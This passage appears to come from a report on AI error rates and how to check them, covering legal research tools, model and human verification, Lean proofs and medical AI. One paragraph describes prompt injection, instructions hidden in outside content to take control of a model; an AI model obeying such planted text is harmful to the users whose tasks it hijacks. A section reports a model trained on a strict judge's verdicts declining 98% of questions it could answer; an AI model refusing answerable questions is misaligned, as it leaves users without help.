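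Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis's and 44% of Westlaw's contained a hallucination, which is closer to the risk for a lawyer who relies on such an answer. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides, failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the questions.

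All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. But Westlaw's and Practical Law's complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so much of their advantage came from answering less. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the companies published little about how their tools work and GPT-4 was instructed to avoid hedging, which may have led it to guess more.

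The two main tools, Lexis and Westlaw, failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for instance, it used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when it had retrieved relevant documents. In one case, it reported the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual ruling in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis therefore had more to gain from better search, and Westlaw from better use of the documents it retrieved. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake.

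The study drew strong objections. The only Thomson Reuters product in its first version was Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was never meant for researching cases and statutes. The legal technology site LawNext reported that a law firm's head of knowledge services ran one of the failed questions through Westlaw's tool and got a correct answer. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that tool. The company then granted access, and the new results were worse for it than the old ones. LawNext reported that they showed a hallucination rate nearly twice that of Lexis.

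LexisNexis objected that the definition of hallucination was too wide and said its own analysis showed a much lower rate. It also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. Besides invented cases, the definition includes real cases that do not support the argument, which can also mislead a lawyer and are harder to spot. Neither company backed its lower figure with public data. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate how often the tools err in everyday use.

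LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the August 2025 release of Westlaw's CoCounsel. The rates of 17% and 33% therefore apply to older versions, and no independent public test of the current ones appears to exist. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, which shows that such errors still occur but not how often.

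Results for other systems are mixed. In a benchmark by the testing firm Vals AI, three legal AI systems and a general one matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy in legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But Fan and colleagues found that about a third of the claims by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were hallucinated even with web search, on legal questions taken mostly from Magesh and colleagues. This rate is per claim and uses a strict citation rule, so it can't be compared with the older rates per answer. Neither model had access to a professional legal database.

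### False sources and closed networks

A system can find a document, read it correctly and still give a wrong answer because the document is wrong. Someone may also have planted a false fact in it, or instructions meant to take control of the model, known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of automated attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. About one attack in 480 still succeeded, and an attacker can publish many pages. The test also doesn't cover false facts, which contain no instruction for the model to resist.

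Restricting the search to a trusted collection reduces this danger but leaves more questions unanswered, as with Ask Practical Law AI. If the restriction meant that the invented service found 60% of documents instead of 80%, its error rate on rare questions would rise to 12.4%, unless the model declined to answer when it found nothing.

Some organisations cannot search the web, either because a query may reveal a patient's illness or a client's merger plans, or because their secure networks have no internet connection. They can instead store a collection of documents on their own machines, as hospitals do when an assistant searches their patient records. For questions the collection doesn't cover, the service has the model's error rate without retrieval, which is at least 20% in the example.

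### Finding the step that fails

An operator can measure both parts of the formula on real questions with known answers. In a sample of 500 rare questions, the hypothetical service would find the document for about 400 and miss it for about 100. The error rate would be 4% when it finds the document, with a margin of error of about 2 points, and 25% when it doesn't, with a margin of about 8.5 points. The missed questions therefore need a larger sample, even though they are less common in use.

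The operator can rerun each question the model got wrong, as Hu and colleagues did. If the model fails with only the correct document, it needs better reading ability or a clearer document. If it fails only when the other search results are present, it may help to pass on fewer of them, remove outdated versions and show each document's date and origin. If the search never found the document, it may be missing from the collection, and the operator then has to add it or have the model decline to answer. Otherwise, the query or the ranking is at fault. The reference answers are worth checking too, since 86% of the faulty ones that Hu and colleagues found were faulty because the facts or the source pages had changed.

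## How far checking the output reduces errors

With retrieval, the invented service still gets 4.1 of its 50 rare questions wrong each day. Checking every answer before release can stop some of these errors, but it will also hold back some correct answers.

Let *e* be the error rate before the check, *s* the share of wrong answers that the check catches, and *a* the share of right answers that it passes. Wrong answers that slip through make up *e*(1 − *s*) of all answers, and right answers that pass make up (1 − *e*)*a*. The residual error rate is the wrong share of what the service releases:

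$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)a}$$

For the rare questions, *e* is 8.2%. If the check passes 95% of right answers and catches 90% of wrong ones, the result is

$$\frac{0.082 \times 0.1}{0.082 \times 0.1 + 0.918 \times 0.95} \approx 0.9\%$$

| Rare questions, per day | Check catches 90% of errors | Check catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers released | 0.41 | 2.05 |
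| Right answers released | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Answers held back | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Residual error rate | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The value of *a* affects safety less than it affects how many answers the service holds back. If the check passed only 75% of right answers, the residual error rate would rise from 0.9% to 1.2%, and the service would hold back 15 answers a day instead of 6.

The service makes 13.6 errors a day, including those on common questions. A check that caught 90% of them would leave 1.4. It would have to catch 99.3% to bring errors down to the limit of 0.1 a day.

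An average value of *s* can hide a weakness on rare questions. Suppose a check catches 95% of errors on common questions and 50% on rare ones, for 81% overall. An operator who measured only the overall figure would not notice that 4.5% of the released answers to rare questions were wrong.

Checks also differ in what a pass can show.

| Checker | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
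| The same model again | The model accepts its own answer | Anything the model does not know |
| Another model | Two models agree | Errors that both models make |
| Comparison with sources | A source supports each claim | The source itself |
| A person | The reviewer found no error | Whatever the reviewer did not know or look up |
| Executed tests | A program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Every other input, and the expectations |
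| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the theorem people need |

### The same model again

Asking a model to check its own answer is easy but usually achieves little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine kinds of task. They measured how much checking lowered the error rate, which for the invented service would be 7.3 points with the better check and 3.7 with the worse. Models gained least from checking themselves, and stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers.

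Recent reasoning models may gain little from further checking because they already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

Models also overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and reports a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), where adding the word "Wait" after the wrong output reduced it by 89.3%. Adding "Wait" works only on errors that the model has the knowledge to catch.

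Lu and colleagues found that checking brought large gains on mathematics and on puzzles like Sudoku, which are much easier to check than to solve. The gains were smaller on questions of fact, because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

### Errors that models share

Checking the output with a second model helps only if that model has information the first one lacks. Developers train their models on much the same public text, so a fact that few documents mention is likely to be rare in every model's training data. The second model should therefore catch a smaller share of errors on rare inputs, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from studies of how often models fail on the same inputs.

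Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When both models have the same error rate *p*, dividing by *p* gives the share of one model's errors that the other repeats. The rest are the errors that a disagreement would expose:

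$$s = (1-p)(1-\rho)$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of the false claims that the first accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, it catches only 58%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about that size in 15 open models. In one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator gains more from measuring particular pairs than from just choosing a checker from another company.

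Lu and colleagues did find that checkers from another model family helped most. This is compatible with the result from Gorbett and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues had checkers judge answers that other models had written, and models tend to accept answers that resemble their own. Gorbett and colleagues removed this bias by using fixed claims that neither model had written.

When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed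 a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Two models that are both guessing will often agree on a multiple-choice question because there are few answers to pick from. If they guess an unknown birthday, they will agree only about once in 365 times. When a question has many possible answers, it should therefore help to have the checker answer it before seeing the first answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested this order and found that checkers became much better at spotting wrong answers when they knew the right one. But a checker that is confident in its own wrong answer will reject right ones. The method also doesn't help with errors that both models make for the same reason, such as confusing someone with a famous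 person who has a similar name.

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

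At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as informative as 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so models would probably share fewer errors where the facts are clear.

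In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Any system that picks one of their answers will therefore get at least 5.2% of the set wrong. That is only 17 problems, and a faulty answer key could account for some of them. On a version of a science test without answer options, every model failed the same 12.7% of questions.

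An operator can set a lower bound on the errors two models share, even if the operator doesn't know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses every case in which both models consistently prefer the false claim, so finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

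### Model judges against human graders

Studies that compare model judges with people allow direct estimates of *s* and *a*. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), both a model judge and two people graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes.

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model got 28.0% of the questions wrong. The judge caught 27.1 of those 28.0 percentage points, so *s* was about 97%, and it passed 85% of the right answers. Returning only the answers it passed would have cut the error rate from 28% to 1.4% but held back 38% of the answers. However, the judge was given the official answer to each question, which a live service would not have.

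Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which concerned the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions of a model judge. By the rule of three (3/*p*), 50 agreements support only a disagreement rate below about 6%. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades on a Polish legal examination differed substantially from those of the human examiners, probably because the examination tested legal writing as well as facts. *Do Before You Judge* reports that judges are generally better at recognising right answers than wrong ones, so *a* tends to be higher than *s*.

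An operator can make a judge stricter to catch more errors, but the judge may then reject many correct answers about unusual subjects. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tightened several open judges until each accepted only 35% of a model's answers. Four judges from four developers then accepted 13–45% of the correct answers about the capitals of former states, compared with 54–92% for present-day states. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but still rejected it because the threshold had risen above 98%.

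The judges also tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer to a PopQA question, at least two of the other three rejected it 76–88% of the time, so a majority vote would usually have rejected it too. If the invented service's check passed only 45% of right answers to rare questions, it would hold back 25 of them a day. If developers use the check's verdicts for training, the model can learn to decline questions it could otherwise answer. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B with a judge that had rejected 11 of 12 right answers about the capitals of former states. The model then declined 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had been able to answer before.

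### Comparing claims with sources

A checker that is given a source document can split an answer into claims and look for a passage that supports each one. This kind of check is better suited to rare facts than one that relies on what another model learned in training, because the checker does not need to have learned the fact beforehand.

In the invented service, the search finds the right document for 40 of the 50 rare questions. Those 40 questions produce 1.6 of the 4.1 errors, and the other 10 produce 2.5. Suppose the check rejects every answer without a supporting document and half of the wrong answers that misread their document. It then stops 3.3 of the 4.1 errors, which leaves a residual error rate of 2%. It also rejects the 7.5 right answers for which the search found no document, so *a* is at most 84%.

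Such a check can fail when it compares words rather than meaning. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that an invented name can look supported because the passage contains some of the same keywords. A document about a similarly named drug could mislead both the model and its checker. Fan and colleagues' automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on 12% of such comparisons.

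Some claims are easy to look up in an authoritative register. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project that compare legal citations with court records. A lookup can establish that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

### Tests and proofs

Running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones can reveal a failure that every model shares. In Chen's study, none of the models produced working code for 7.9% of the programming problems. Testing exposed these failures, whereas a vote among the models would have accepted a wrong program each time.

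Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. A program that calculates drug doses could pass a hundred tests with adult patients and still calculate the wrong dose for an infant. If the model that wrote the program also writes the tests, both may contain the same error.

A proof covers every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave the checking to software such as Lean, a language in which they can write both theorems and proofs.

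On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. Lean's community certified it a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

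1. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland logged many of these checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. People could therefore trust an enormous output without trusting the model that produced it or understanding its argument.

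The proof-checking software still carries a small risk of error. During 2026, AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel, the component that every proof must pass, and in other checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this led developers to build checkers with their own proofs of correctness. Two of these were among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. The actual theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The post's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

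An expert can spot this in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The post describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no human is known to have checked carefully. It also reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume the code proved the main theorem.

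The same gap exists outside mathematics and is usually wider. A company could prove that a program applies a tax formula correctly in every case, but the proof would not show that the formula is still the law. Most questions to the invented service have no formal statement to prove.

### Human reviewers

People's errors are less correlated with one another than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Human reviewers can also check a database or call an expert, though they may not do so.

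Fabricated legal citations are among the easiest errors to catch, since a lawyer can look up each case. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

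Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, but licensed lawyers accounted for 496 of the 1,598 recorded by 9 June 2026, according to American Legal Blogger. In one US social security appeal, a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited were fabricated, misleading or unsupported (Cronkite News, 2025). A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI answer to a web search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

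Nobody knows how many filings used AI, so these counts can't be turned into error rates. They also leave out fabrications that went unnoticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and generally only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The growth in cases may partly reflect more use of AI and more alert judges. Still, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

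Experiments show that reviewers also go along with wrong suggestions when they do look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that were presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed system catches nine in ten errors, far more than these radiologists did.

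Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with text in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Among 80 people checking factual claims, those who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with the search engine. A service should therefore give its reviewers the sources and preferably have them form their own answer before they see the model's.

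### Where to spend review time

The most that a review is worth is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the harm of an error. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the value for the invented service is

$$8.2\% \times 0.9 \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$74$$

for a rare question and $9 for a common one. Suppose each review costs $20. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $20,000 a day, more than the $13,600 that the errors cost. Reviewing only the 50 rare ones would cost $1,000 and save about $3,700.

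Common answers become worth reviewing if a cheap automatic check first selects which ones people should review. With *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.95, the check would flag about 56 of the 950 common answers, including 8.6 of the 9.5 wrong ones. If people reviewed those 56 and all 50 rare answers, they would do 106 reviews a day for about $2,100. The service would then release 2.2 errors a day, down from 13.6 but still 22 times its limit.

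This plan sends every answer to a rare question to a person because automatic checks are probably weakest there. The service can use name counts to identify rare questions, and it can also send reviewers the questions for which the search found no good document. Disagreement between models is another reason to review an answer, but two models can make the same error, so their agreement is a poor reason to skip review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find these shared errors. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, so an operator should not rely on it for unfamiliar questions.

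The operator can measure how many errors the reviewers and the automatic check catch by planting known wrong answers among the real ones and removing them before release. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 84% and 96%. The planted errors should include plausible mistakes about rare subjects, scored separately.

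## Accuracy in medicine compared with clinicians

A hospital that rejects an AI tool because it makes mistakes still relies on clinicians, who also make mistakes. For this decision, the current human error rate is often a better standard than a fixed limit, and the two can lead to different decisions. With retrieval, checks and review, the hypothetical service still makes 2.2 errors a day, 22 times its limit. But if the staff who now answer the same 1,000 questions get 1% of them wrong, they make 10 errors a day, and rejecting the service would leave its users worse off.

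Comparing error rates assumes that one error does about as much harm as another. This may be false if language models make kinds of errors that clinicians don't. For example, a clinician who picks a diagnosis code from a list can pick the wrong one, but a language model can produce a code that doesn't exist. Hospitals have built their safeguards around human errors, and unfamiliar kinds of errors may get past them.

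One fault in a tool can affect many patients. Suppose 100 doctors each see 1,000 patients a year and misdiagnose 2% of them. Together they make 2,000 errors, and a dangerous gap in one doctor's knowledge affects at most 1,000 patients. If all 100 rely on a tool with an error rate of 1%, they make only 1,000 errors, but every error could come from the same fault. A patient who seeks a second opinion could also get the same wrong answer. But a single correction could then fix the problem for everyone.

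When a tool is wrong, it can also be unclear whether the hospital, the developer or the doctor who accepted the output is responsible. Each can blame the others, and the cause of the error may go uncorrected.

Finally, the result depends on which clinicians the tool is compared with and what help they have.

### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its system MAI-DxO had diagnosed difficult cases far more accurately than doctors in a study published in *Science*. The system uses several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22%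 without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The system's error rate was 17% on the hard cases, compared with 64% for the physicians, and 20% on the emergency cases, compared with 53%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

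Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient would receive largely the same treatment as with the true diagnosis. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on 5, and in 4 of those the model's score was too low. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The physicians' working conditions probably matter more. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version were all generalists and could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that these resources define modern medical practice and that 21 doctors were too few for broad conclusions. The 2026 study allowed references, which met part of this objection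 and raised the physicians' score by 14 points.

The doctors still worked alone, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they weren't specialists working together. A generalist who can't explain a patient's symptoms would normally refer the patient to a specialist. Under the 2025 rules, doctors could finish a case only by naming a diagnosis, so those who would sensibly have abstained had to guess. The 36% measures how well generalists solve such cases alone, which is a fair comparison for a clinic with no specialist to call, but not for a large teaching hospital.

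The AI system may also have had an advantage from its training data. The 2025 version used cases that the journal published between 2017 and 2025, and Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest partly to check whether models had memorised the answers. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results in the 2026 study. These models' training data may include many of the published cases, so a rare disease in the test was not necessarily a rare input. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and that the simulated panel adds a further gain.

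Simulated patients also differ from real ones because their findings are already in words, so nobody has to notice a faint rash or decide whether a confused patient's account is reliable. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test for such systems is deciding how urgently patients need care when the information is unstructured and incomplete, and that clinicians still do this better. Because cases from a medical journal end in a diagnosis worth publishing, they can't show how often a system would diagnose a disease in someone who is well. EconoTimes notes that the study also did not establish whether patients would be healthier.

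In an earlier study, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used records of real emergency patients to compare an OpenAI model with two experienced physicians at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital. The model did better overall, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview, which is far behind current models. The study is better evidence about ordinary cases than a simulation built from journal articles. But two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and hospital staff had already examined the patients and recorded the findings.

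Before reaching a final diagnosis, doctors also need a list of possible ones to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible ones. A system can therefore score well on final diagnoses and still be a poor guide in the first hour of care.

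### Invented medical codes

Assigning codes to diagnoses looks like an easier task. SNOMED CT is a vocabulary that gives each clinical concept a numeric code so that computers can exchange and search medical records. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models assign these codes to terms in hospital discharge summaries and counted the codes that did not exist in the current US edition.

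| What the model receives and does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only; finds terms and their exact positions | 13.6% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Text only; finds terms and counts their occurrences | 10.9% | 13.6% | 17.8% |
| Text with the terms already marked | 13.6% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Five candidate codes for each term it found | 0.003% | 0% | 0.003% |

Born and colleagues also report much higher rates, of about 20% to 55%, for the settings without candidate codes. These rates count each distinct code once, however often the model gives it. If a model gives one real code eight times and two invented codes once each, 20% of its output is invented, but 67% of its distinct codes are. The lower figures are therefore the better estimate of how many entries in a hospital's records would be invalid.

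All three models invented more codes when the terms were marked for them than when they listed the terms themselves, by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, even though marking was meant to make the task easier. One likely reason is that they had to give a code for each marked term, while even the best model missed nearly half the terms when choosing its own. The effect is small, and compared with the first setting, marking the terms made a clear difference only for GPT-5.2, whose rate of invented codes rose by about 2 points.

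A program can catch invented codes by looking each one up in the official list. Most also fail a simpler test, because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is calculated from the others and the models usually got it wrong. Born and colleagues also found retired codes and codes from the British health service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. A lookup would catch these only if its list were limited to the active codes in the hospital's own edition.

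But a lookup would not catch the more common error, a real code for the wrong concept. When the terms were already marked, 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's codes were right, 14% did not exist, and 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. Removing the invented codes would leave a list in which nearly half were wrong. Supplying candidate codes almost eliminated invented ones, but the share of GPT-5.2's codes that were correct fell from 72% to 16%. Born and colleagues used a simple, unoptimised search, so a better one might do much better.

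These accuracy figures need some caution because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used a commercial language-processing engine to produce many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their product. A model that chose a slightly broader concept than the engine did would be marked wrong. The rates of invented codes don't have this weakness, because checking whether a code exists doesn't require the reference answers. None of the models is current, and newer ones may invent fewer codes.

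### Common conditions with obscure codes

How common a concept was had almost no correlation with the share of invented codes, although earlier sections showed that models make more errors on rare facts. Born and colleagues estimated each concept's frequency by counting it in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.04, so frequency accounted for about 0.15% of the variation.

The terms that most often led to invented codes help explain why. Many were abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell. Doctors often write "MCV" but rarely write its SNOMED CT code next to it. A model can therefore use the term correctly without having learned its code, which is arbitrary. The relevant frequency is how often the term and its code appear together in the training data, which discharge summaries don't show.

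The researchers' method may also have hidden part of the link. At least half of the concepts in their annotated data appear no more than twice. For a given model and setting, a concept that appears twice can only have an invented share of 0%, 50% or 100%, and this much noise weakens any correlation. A standard correlation also measures how well a straight line fits the data, but frequency may have a strong effect among very rare concepts and none among the rest. Born and colleagues did find slightly more invented codes for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), and suggest that general codes appear more often in training data.

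The result also covers only codes that don't exist. Rare conditions might still lead to more real codes for the wrong concept, which were the more common error, so the result doesn't show that models are as reliable on rare diseases as on common ones. A hospital can still conclude that counting how often a term appears in its notes is a poor way to find the codes that need review.

### A record assistant in seven hospitals

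Some hospitals already use AI tools to summarise real patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. They built an automatic detector that splits a summary into individual details and checks each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 details in 671 summaries.

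This is the share of details that the detector flagged. It flagged about 7 of the roughly 60 details in the average summary, so most summaries probably had at least one flagged detail. The detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of the 295 details they checked. If that holds for the other summaries, the true error rate could be from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the detector's mistakes are mostly false alarms or missed errors. The physicians checked details from only five summaries, so even this range is uncertain.

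A rate per detail also counts a wrong appointment date the same as a wrong drug dose. To estimate the harm, clinicians would have to sort the flagged details by what could happen if a doctor believed them. The rate also excludes omissions, and the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This may not be a fault, because hospital notes are repetitive, but one unused note could contain the patient's only mention of an allergy. When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one only 37.9% of the time.

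In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of scepticism. It could equally be a warning, because nearly half of the clinicians would do little to catch about seven questionable details per summary. The 12% figure doesn't show whether the tool is worse than clinicians, whose own summaries also contain errors and omissions. To compare the two, a hospital would have to put clinicians' summaries through the same check.

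### Patients who speak other languages

A tool that works well in English may be less reliable for patients who use another language. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages, including four with little training text (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). They told the models to decline when unsure and measured how often the models declined instead of answering incorrectly.

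All the models did worst in these four languages, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali to 84%, while the small model Phi-4-mini's fell from 91% to 24.5%. A hospital that tested Phi-4-mini only in Russian would have no reason to expect such a large drop.

Models trained specifically for medicine did badly even in the middle group of languages, declining only 40% to 42% of the time, compared with 71% to 95% for general models. PhantomBench similarly found that some medical models are more likely than general ones to explain invented terms.

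Another test added a risk factor, such as a family history of a disease, and an instruction to disregard it, so the answer should have stayed the same. The answers changed more in the four languages with little training text than in widely used ones such as English and Spanish. However, a program judged how similar the answers were, and it may also work less well in those four languages. The 13 models are also older than today's, so the differences between languages are better treated as a reason for caution than as current error rates.

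### What a hospital would have to measure

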